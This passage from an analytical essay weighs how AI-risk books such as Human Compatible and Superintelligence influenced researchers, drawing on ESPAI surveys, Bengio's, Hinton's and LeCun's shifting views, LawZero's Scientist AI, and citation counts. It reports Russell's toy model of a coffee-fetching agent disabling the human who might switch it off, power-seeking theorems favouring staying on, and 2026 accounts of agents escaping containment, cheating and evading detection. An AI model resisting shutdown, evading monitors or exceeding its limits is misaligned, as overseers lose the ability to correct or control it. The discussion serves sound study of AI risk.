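The 2023 survey added four venues, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which brought in people from a wider range of AI specialties. Grace and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full 2023 sample on some questions and found very similar opinions. The new venues cannot have affected the rise between 2016 and 2022, because both rounds drew on the same two conferences.

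However, the mix of researchers had changed. Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area for a median of five years, so about half had started in or after 2018. Many of the people who agreed with Russell in 2022 or 2023 were probably still students when AI Impacts first asked the question. The rise may therefore have come from newcomers who arrived already sympathetic, rather than from established researchers changing their minds. AI Impacts did contact earlier respondents again in 2022 to follow the same people over time, but the main trend compares different groups.

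In AI Impacts' ESPAI surveys, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers helps to date this change. Baobao Zhang, who co-authored the first ESPAI, conducted it with other colleagues. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), respondents rated themselves on average as moderately familiar with AI safety, and on a similar question, 68% thought that it should have a higher priority than it did.

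Taken at face value, the survey results show that nearly all of the increase had happened by 2019. Of the five books, only *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* had been out long enough by then to contribute much, and much else had happened in AI since 2016. The answers in 2022 and 2023 were almost the same, so the release of ChatGPT between those rounds seems to have made little difference to this opinion.

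One weakness of the comparison is that the surveys described AI safety differently. Zhang and her colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anyone opposes. AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gives long-term existential risk as one of its examples. AI Impacts also warns that much of Zhang's data is not directly comparable because her team reworded many of the questions.

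Some evidence suggests that the wording of this question doesn't matter much. In 2023 AI Impacts gave part of its sample a version that added work on biased AI models to the examples of safety research, and the answers did not differ significantly. But adding one example to a list is a smaller change than replacing the definition. The early date for the increase is plausible, though the exact figure of 68% deserves less weight. Zhang's question also did not contain Russell's argument, so the rise in agreement with him could have come later.

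### Estimates of extinction

The press has paid more attention to another set of ESPAI questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 round said in various ways that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts had asked a broader question, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

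Respondents' estimates of extinction risk are less steady than their answers about Russell's passage. In 2022 one group gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, while another gave 10% for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy could come from chance differences between the groups, or from the tendency to find a more detailed story more believable. Grace and colleagues also mention a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

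Concern seems to have risen less between the 2023 and 2024 rounds than the median suggests. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many choose 5% and many choose 10%, a small shift is enough to move the median from one to the other. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In 2024, 51% did across all versions.

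Respondents don't have to estimate probabilities to answer Russell's question, so it avoids most of these difficulties. It is a better measure of agreement with the books' central argument, though newspapers rarely quote it.

### Who replies

By 2024, only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the survey will exaggerate agreement with the argument. The falling response rate could also create a false upward trend in agreement if uninterested people stopped replying faster than worried ones.

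Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She considers the 2023 response rate of 15% typical or even high for such a large survey, and points to a recent one of similar size that got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known the survey would ask about risk. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If the questions about risk had annoyed sceptics, more of them would presumably have given up halfway.

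Some people might also recognise the organisers and guess what the survey is about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and the response rates were similar. She concedes this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

Her best argument is that respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall, and enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that group's figure.

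The 2023 paper is less clear about how people who had thought a lot about AI answered. In one table, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. In another, the median answer of both groups is 5%. The median can't be 5% if 71% of the group answered more than 10%, so one of the tables must be wrong. The discrepancy matters because having too many respondents who have thought hard about AI would distort the results only if they answer differently from the rest.

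All these replies defend the estimates of extinction, and Grace does not discuss the question about Russell's argument. But it is possible to estimate the most that enthusiasts could have distorted the answers to that question. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of such machines "a great deal" of thought. If the same proportion of those who saw Russell's passage were enthusiasts, and all of them called the problem very important or higher, excluding them would lower the share who gave those answers from 54% to about 49%.

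That calculation accounts for an excess of worried respondents but not for missing sceptics. For the first round, Grace and her colleagues compared respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023 the differences were larger. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Portfolio adds that the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round because they publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This matters less for a question about academic AI than for one about the whole industry. The shortage of highly cited researchers matters more, because they supervise the doctoral students and most influence what a department works on.

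Nobody knows whether the researchers who did not take the survey would have disagreed with Russell. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys like this one may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined the survey to explain why. Twelve answered, and two said they did not want to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research. One thought the research would help campaigns to slow AI down. The answers also included a concern that long-term risks draw attention away from systemic problems.

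## Senior deep learning researchers who changed their minds

Highly cited researchers were less likely than others to answer the ESPAI survey, but a few of the most prominent have explained their views at length in public. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton began to warn that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun did not join them, although he had heard the same arguments and seen the same chatbots.

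Bengio's case is the most useful for judging how much a book can influence a researcher, because he read *Human Compatible* before it was published and has since written about how much it changed his thinking.

### Bengio and *Human Compatible*

Bengio had come across the idea of AI risk before Russell's book. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview that the journalist Garrison Lovely recorded in autumn 2023, he said he first met the idea about a decade earlier. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was already very concerned about it, but Bengio didn't pay much attention.

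Bengio's fullest account of the effect of Russell's book is his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Reading and evaluating a preprint of it made him more aware that superhuman AI could be an existential risk if people lost control of it. He followed Russell's argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still believed AI research was on a good course overall, given some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

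Bengio still recommended the book. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes him calling it "essential reading if you care about our future". Anyone counting endorsements in October 2019 would have counted him as a success for Russell. He knew the argument and accepted much of it, but he went on with the same research, trying to give deep learning what psychologists call system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate reasoning.

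### His reasons for setting the risk aside

The essay lists several reasons that Bengio found convincing at the time and that he says remained common among AI researchers. He told Lovely that five or ten years earlier, he might also have said that people would simply build AI to do what they wanted. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) added that he used to tell himself others would find fixes in time. The table compares these reasons with the premises of the value misalignment argument.

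| Bengio's reason | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is decades or centuries away | None |
| Systems in the lab are too incompetent to feel like a threat | None: the third premise predicts little harm from weak systems |
| Society will gain a great deal from AI before then | None |
| Future AI will probably work differently, so it is hard to design safety mechanisms now | None directly, though the first would fail if future AI did not pursue objectives |
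| People will build AI to do what they want | The second |
| Others will find fixes in time | None directly: it assumes that people can overcome the difficulty in the second |

Most of these reasons are compatible with the whole argument, since Bengio could accept every premise and still conclude that he had no need to act for decades. Only his belief that people would just build AI to do what they wanted contradicts a premise. He credits Russell with making him question that belief, and told Lovely that after reading the book he began to realize the problem was not so easy.

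Russell had also tried to undermine the objection about timing. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, reports a cautionary tale that Russell was telling AI researchers. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk because it irritated him, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's point was that nobody can safely say a breakthrough is far off. The point is good, but it gives no reason to think a particular breakthrough is near, and Bengio did not shorten his long forecast.

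### The exchange with LeCun in 2019

Bengio also discussed the argument in public at the time. On 26 September 2019, twelve days before *Human Compatible* came out, LeCun shared "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Facebook, an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell, Bengio and several others joined the discussion in the comments.

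Russell answered with a toy model. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a human may switch it off before it succeeds. The agent also has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the agent off with probability *p*. The agent's expected reward is then 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It should therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small, even if it has no hatred or built-in survival instinct.

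Zador objected that killing people is a risky plan because they may retaliate. In Russell's model, this adds a penalty, *c*, for pressing the button, and the agent presses it only when *c* is smaller than *p*. The objection shows that a machine will not always attack people who might switch it off. But retaliation can do less harm to a more powerful machine, so its *c* is lower. Zador added that an omnipotent robot could protect its off switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

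LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He listed several ways out:

- The robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers can put safeguards into the objective and add more when they see bad behaviour.
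- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

He also thought that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of intelligent animals that do not try to dominate.

The argument then turned to Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. LeCun considered it normal for people to notice the side effects of a bad objective and then change the objective. Russell thought the example proved his case, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

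The example supports both of them up to a point, because Facebook chose a poor objective and then changed it. It doesn't show whether people could still change the objective of a system capable enough to resist. LeCun also thought this was where they disagreed. He accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a dangerously powerful system with a bad objective that they could not modify. He therefore accepted much of the second premise and rejected the fourth, about resisting correction. He also thought the first premise did not describe AI at the time, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their task without regard to the objective.

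Bengio mostly mediated. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to run the remaining risk. He liked Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about the effects of its actions and avoid those that might hurt people. He found it hard to rule out AI systems that could foil attempts to set their objectives. He said such machines were "not for tomorrow", but that it was not too early to start thinking about the problem.

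These comments support most of what Bengio wrote in 2023. In 2019 he understood the argument, thought it mattered, and thought the danger was distant. But he seems too hard on his earlier self about misuse. In the essay, he says he was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe, yet in the 2019 exchange he raised misuse himself, asking how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. People who change their minds may exaggerate how blind they were before, so his comments at the time are better evidence than his later recollections.

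### What ChatGPT changed

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew increasingly impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually appeared to reason. GPT-4 did even better, probably without any fundamentally new design principle. Its developers had used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data.

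He had also spent over two years on a new way to train large neural networks, which he thought might give them the reasoning ability they lacked. If he was right, existing systems needed little else to reach human-level AI. He cut his estimate of how long that would take from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The new estimate removed several of his old reasons at once. He no longer thought that human-level AI was distant or that the systems were too incompetent to worry him. If developers could reach human-level AI mainly by scaling up existing systems, safety researchers also had something concrete to study. He still expected AI to bring benefits, but he now thought they couldn't make up for outcomes as bad as nuclear war.

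He signed the 2023 open letter that urged caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

By 2026 Bengio was putting more weight on psychology to explain his earlier view. In the Transformer letter he says he fell into motivated reasoning, believing what he had to believe to keep doing work he loved. If so, "it is decades away" may have been partly an excuse, and a rebuttal from Russell might have achieved little because Bengio would have found another excuse. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises his position similarly, saying that after ChatGPT he could no longer hide behind the thought that the risks were far off.

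### Hinton in 2015 and 2023

Long before ChatGPT, Hinton doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. In 2015 he was the keynote speaker at a Royal Society conference in London, where Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

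Khatchadourian asked Hinton afterwards whether people could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton thus accepted something close to the books' conclusion eight years before he became known for it, and continued his work. Earlier that day Bostrom had complained that people tended to think either that the problem was probably hopeless or that it would more or less solve itself, and that both views implied nobody had to make an effort now. Hinton told Bostrom he was in the hopeless camp. LeCun's 2019 comments put him near the camp that expected the problem to solve itself.

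Hinton's forecast had changed by May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely. He says in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His remark to Bostrom supports this, since 2070 was 55 years off when he made it. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that Hinton had suddenly switched his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but now considered AI a relatively imminent "existential threat".

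Hinton explained his change of mind by pointing to hardware, since many copies of a digital model can learn separately and immediately share what they learn. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. Bengio also found the point persuasive, noting that people can convey only about 39 bits per second by speaking.

Hinton does not appear to have credited any of the five books with his change of mind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the ease of copying software and sharing memories among the advantages of digital minds, so Hinton could have met the idea there or in conversation with Bostrom. But he had worked on neural networks for decades and would have known that software can be copied. Before he changed his mind, he had lacked a reason to think that models like these could already compete with brains.

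### LeCun, Ng and other sceptics

LeCun has continued to disagree. In June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that LeCun has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog post, describes another dispute between LeCun and Bengio over whether AI systems should have goals, after Bengio told a summit in Delhi that they should make predictions without having goals.

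LeCun had debated the argument in detail with Russell and could restate it accurately, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain his position. He proposes giving machines objectives that people can correct through training, much as they teach children how to behave. He expects this to be easier with machines because engineers can alter them directly.

Some of LeCun's assumptions have aged badly. In 2019 he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes incidents from the preceding months in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. LeCun could fairly answer that people found out and stepped in, as he had said they would. But agents that try to hide what they are doing are harder to correct than the ones he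 described.

In March 2015, Andrew Ng objected to worrying about AI risk so early, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without thinking about what people would breathe or eat there. If timing had been Ng's only objection, ChatGPT might have changed his mind, as it changed Bengio's.

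Ng raised a different objection. He discussed the risks with Hinton in June 2023, and that December he described a small experiment in his newsletter, *The Batch*. He gave GPT-4 access to a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people were the biggest cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

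This is some evidence against a crude version of the second premise. GPT-4 had learned in training that cutting emissions should not involve killing everyone, so nobody had to tell it. This is much weaker evidence about a system that pursues an objective hard over a long period, because choosing among a few functions in a chat puts little pressure on the model to find the harmful trade-offs that Russell worries about.

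Other sceptics whom Khatchadourian interviewed in 2015 also talked about timing. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it ridiculous to discuss such things because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who had once given a short reply to a talk by Bostrom, said that much of the disagreement arose because people had different time scales in mind.

In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and that it would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for pictures. Poggio dismissed its captions as automatic associations without understanding. He conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how anyone could decide. He may have been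 right about the network, but his reaction shows that surprising progress does not always change the minds of people who did not expect it.

### Whether the book prepared the change

Bengio told Lovely that two things had changed his mind. Russell's book had made him see that controlling AI was hard, and he later revised his timeline for AI. He put it as "one plus one equals two". On this account, the book had little visible effect for more than three years, until his timeline changed.

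Bengio may have reached that half of his view without *Human Compatible*. Hinton changed his mind in the same months, apparently without help from any book. Bengio also read more about AI safety after ChatGPT came out, and he says he concluded after that reading that nobody could make an agent controllable. A few weeks with the technical literature could have been enough to convince him. His own accounts also differ on when he came to understand the risk. In his 2023 essay he wrote that he had understood Russell's argument in 2019, but in January 2026 he told Goldman that he "started to understand" the possibility of catastrophic risks from very powerful AI about three years earlier.

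LeCun and Ng saw the same systems arrive but did not change their minds, so evidence of rapid progress was not enough on its own. When ChatGPT came out, Bengio and Hinton already thought that control might be hard, while LeCun thought it would be fairly easy. This fits the idea that people change course only if they believe both that progress is rapid and that control might be hard. If so, a book could persuade them of the second point in advance. Four people are too few to establish this, and LeCun also disagrees with Bengio and Hinton about how dangerous current systems are, which could be another reason he did not change his mind.

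*Human Compatible* most likely helped Bengio change his mind sooner. By the time GPT-4 came out, his belief that people would simply build AI to do what they wanted had already weakened, so a new forecast was enough to alarm him. Without the book, he might have needed several more months, or he might have fallen back on that belief as a new reason not to worry.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl may have been persuaded by a book alone, three years before ChatGPT. In his advance praise for *Human Compatible*, quoted on the CHAI page, he says the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns. Pearl is a senior researcher, but not in deep learning; he won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty and causation. A line of praise in a book's publicity is thin evidence, though, and it doesn't show how sceptical he had been or whether he did anything differently afterwards.

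Bengio and Hinton are also not typical of their colleagues. Agreement with Russell's passage in ESPAI hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so most researchers did not change their minds as these two did when ChatGPT appeared. And a researcher who read *Superintelligence* in 2014, was unmoved and never thought about it again has little reason to publish an essay saying so.

### Bengio and Hinton since 2023

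Bengio later changed his research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about $35 million. In October 2026 Bengio said that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. He told 80,000 Hours that he spends basically all his time on the project, apart from his policy work.

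The project is called Scientist AI. Developers first train a chatbot to predict what a person would write next, and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks that the first stage can teach the chatbot human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second gives it instrumental goals. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true.

Its training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from records of what people have said. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the system should look for the best explanation of why they say it, which is that they hold a false belief. Bengio compares the result to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains.

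LawZero wants to use this predictor first as a guardrail. When an ordinary AI agent proposes an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm, and the guardrail could block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio hopes to later turn the predictor itself into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

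This remedy differs from Russell's assistance game, in which the machine still acts for people. Bengio starts by removing the objective, so the first premise of the argument no longer applies. The guardrail does resemble what he praised in Russell's work in 2019, a machine that avoids actions whose uncertain consequences might hurt people. Russell may have influenced this part of the design, but Bengio had long been interested in reasoning and could have arrived at it independently.

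It isn't clear that Scientist AI will work. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for the predictor. Bengio says the mathematics gives conditions under which the AI is vanishingly unlikely to do harm of its own accord. According to 80,000 Hours, critics say the approach would be less solid in practice and may arrive too late, because frontier systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars.

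The work has made Bengio more hopeful about the technical problem. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. By April he thought a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, because he could now see a way to avoid the latter. The agent incidents later that year alarmed him again. In October he called for a slowdown and asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. In November he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

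Since leaving Google at 75, Hinton has mostly given talks and interviews. Galchen (2024), in *Are We Doomed?*, describes him lecturing to University of Chicago students that January, cheerful and apparently certain that everything would go terribly wrong. He joked that he had timed his life perfectly, since he would die before the end. In October 2025 he, Bengio and Russell signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

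Hinton has become a little less hopeless. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, since a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He had mentioned the same example to Khatchadourian ten years earlier.

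## Who cites the books

Few researchers have described a book's effect on them as fully as Bengio has, but all who publish cite their sources. Even without a survey, these citations can in principle show how widely academic AI researchers took up the five books. They are hard to interpret, though, especially for books read in many disciplines.

A book's citation count is the number of works in a database that include it in their reference lists. Citations from critics and from people who haven't read the book count the same as citations from admirers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship, avoids using citations partly because they are a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive an idea.

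### Why the databases disagree

A book's citation count depends on which works the database searches. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) explains that Google Scholar crawls the web and indexes anything structured like an academic document, while Scopus selects its sources journal by journal. *A New Era in Citation and Bibliometric Analyses* found that Google Scholar also covers books, theses, preprints and technical reports.

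*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) reviews research that found that OpenAlex, a free database, indexes more journals than Scopus. It also describes a comparison of about 3.1 million citations to 2,500 documents, in which Google Scholar had the widest coverage of the databases tested, including OpenAlex's predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph.

If a doctoral student cites *Life 3.0* in a preprint, in the conference version of the same paper, and in her thesis, Google Scholar may find all three citations. Scopus will find one at most if it covers the conference but not the preprint or the thesis. The gap between the two counts is probably wide in AI, where researchers routinely post preprints. But the larger count isn't necessarily more accurate, because the preprint and the conference paper are the same work. *A new methodology for comparing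 Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) examined how much double counts like this affected citation totals.

Citations to books are also harder to count than citations to articles. A journal article usually has one title and one year, but a successful book has hardback and paperback editions, translations and published extracts. If a database fails to merge these versions, it splits the book's citations among several records.

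### What the available counts are worth

No dated citation totals from two databases are available for any of the five books, so they can't be ranked fairly here. The available figures are for Bostrom's and Ord's books, and they mostly illustrate errors in automated counts.

AcademicInfluence, a website that ranks scholars, lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence* on its page *Nick Bostrom*. The count is undated, but the page includes works from 2022, so it dates from that year or later. The true number of citing works is probably much higher, because the databases omit many of them.

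*Superintelligence* comes first in the site's list of Bostrom's works, but the site lists his paper on whether we live in a computer simulation under two slightly different titles, with 397 and 244 citations. The combined total of 641 would put the paper ahead of the book, unless many of the same works are counted in both records. The list also includes a 2014 paper on the damage caused by fracture fluid, which Bostrom presumably did not write, and an entry called "FREE SUPERINTELLIGENCE: PATHS, DANGERS, STRATEGIES PDF".

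The site's page on Toby Ord lists several of his papers from 2020 and 2021 but omits *The Precipice*, his best-known book, so anyone relying on the page would conclude that nobody had cited the book.

Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile built on OpenAlex data, lists 3,100 citations across all 47 of his papers. AcademicInfluence lists 3,410 for his eight most cited works alone. Part of the difference arises because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which excludes many recent papers and disadvantages authors whose subject is growing quickly.

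Sales figures are easier to find, but they reveal little about academic use, because most people who buy a bestseller never write a paper. According to a case study for the REF, the United Kingdom's periodic assessment of university research, *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies. That is about 400 copies for each of the 611 citations, though neither figure is precise enough to put much weight on the ratio. The case study also had to demonstrate influence outside universities, which would explain its emphasis on sales, online audiences and policy.

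### Which disciplines cite them

No reliable breakdown is available of the books' citations by field, whether computer science, philosophy, law, social science, business or medicine. Rankless attempts something similar for Bostrom as an author, but its results show that automatic labels can be unreliable. It files 22 of his 47 papers under astronomy and astrophysics and 15 under cognitive neuroscience. Bostrom is a philosopher, and the astronomy label may well come from his writing about human extinction and extraterrestrial life. Rankless also lists the same topics, with the same numbers of papers, for the researchers who often cite him, and those numbers cannot describe the sources of 3,100 citations.

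A very small sample at least shows some variety. Four papers that turned up in web searches on AI risk all list *Superintelligence* among their references:

- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI
- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the AI safety literature that also lists *The Precipice*
- *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which looks at techniques from other safety-critical industries that AI developers could adopt
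- the philosophy paper on charismatic extinction threats

Only the first of the four papers is mainly a proposal for building AI. Four papers are too few to establish proportions, and searches about AI risk would miss a management article that mentions *Life 3.0* in a paragraph on automation.

Citation habits across AI are a better basis for a prediction. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph to trace references into and out of AI from 1950 onwards. They found that early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. *evolution of AI*, a summary on co-author Iyad Rahwan's site (rahwan.me), adds that AI now also relies less on psychology and cognitive science.

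The change makes sense, because philosophers were more useful to someone trying to decide in 1960 what it would mean for a machine to know something than to someone trying to make a neural network train faster in 2018, who needed an optimisation result and a benchmark.

If this pattern holds, *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book from 2014, should receive few citations from AI papers, however many it gets elsewhere. *The Precipice* should receive even fewer, since AI is only one of the hazards it covers. *Human Compatible* should do better because its author is a computer scientist and much of it presents technical work. Citations of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* are harder to predict. It covers machine learning research, but Christian did not do that research, and researchers can cite the original papers instead.

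Frank and colleagues did not test any of this. They published in February 2019, before three of the five books came out, and they studied whole fields. Even if a few hundred alignment papers cited Bostrom constantly, they would barely change an average over many thousands of papers on vision, speech and translation. A database might also classify *Superintelligence* as computer science because of its title, and it would then count a computer scientist's citation of Bostrom, a philosopher, as a citation within computer science.

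Citations from other fields to AI research may matter more for the books' citation totals. Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, do not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. They think AI research has become harder for outsiders to follow because researchers increasingly publish at specialised conferences and industry does more of the work. Frank notes in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that social scientists are less likely to cite research from industry.

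A law professor who needs a source for the claim that AI could escape human control will probably cite a readable book from Oxford University Press rather than search conference proceedings. If many people outside AI do the same, a high citation total for *Superintelligence* would mainly show its success in law, ethics and politics, and would be poor evidence that AI researchers had taken it up. This is a guess, but one could check it without a citation database by calculating the share of NeurIPS papers that cite any of the five books in each year from 2015 to 2020.

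### Passing and substantive citations

Even that exercise would count all references equally. A passing citation, often in the introduction, supports a remark the paper could do without. A substantive one supplies a definition, hypothesis or problem that the paper then works on. A rough way to tell them apart is to delete the sentence containing the reference and see whether the rest of the paper still makes sense.

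In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI agents without writing down a reward. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function to the answers. The paper became one of the most influential in alignment because developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. In the introduction, the team cites *Superintelligence* and two other works for recent concerns that AI systems' objectives may not match human values. The book explains why someone might want the method, but the method doesn't come from it, and the paper would work just as well without the reference.

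Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) cite the book in a similar way in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presents small test environments for unsafe behaviour. They name Bostrom as one of several public figures who had called for more safety research. They also cite a 2014 article by Hawking, Russell and others that appeared before *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cites the book for extreme scenarios that it considers unnecessary for discussing accidents.

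Passing citations have some value as evidence. They show that these teams, who worked on alignment, knew the book, thought it a suitable reference for why their subject mattered, and perhaps agreed with it to some extent. They don't show that the book changed what the teams worked on, and a researcher may well finish a project before choosing the reference that justifies it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) made much more use of the books' ideas in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They start from the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals. They attribute this hypothesis to Bostrom, to Russell's *Human Compatible* and to the earlier AI theorist Stephen Omohundro, and it is close to the fourth premise of the value misalignment argument. They then define power mathematically, roughly as an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals,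 and prove that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If nothing is known about its reward function, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Staying on is then the best choice in three cases out of four, although nobody gave the agent a preference for survival. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be the best choice in 99 cases out of 100.

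The hypothesis is the subject of the paper by Turner and colleagues, which also cites the opposing article by LeCun and Zador. The paper therefore took up a dispute between the books and their critics that mathematics could help with. However, the theorems concern agents that act optimally. They do not establish that the systems developers train will behave this way, so a sceptic like LeCun could accept every proof and still doubt the hypothesis.

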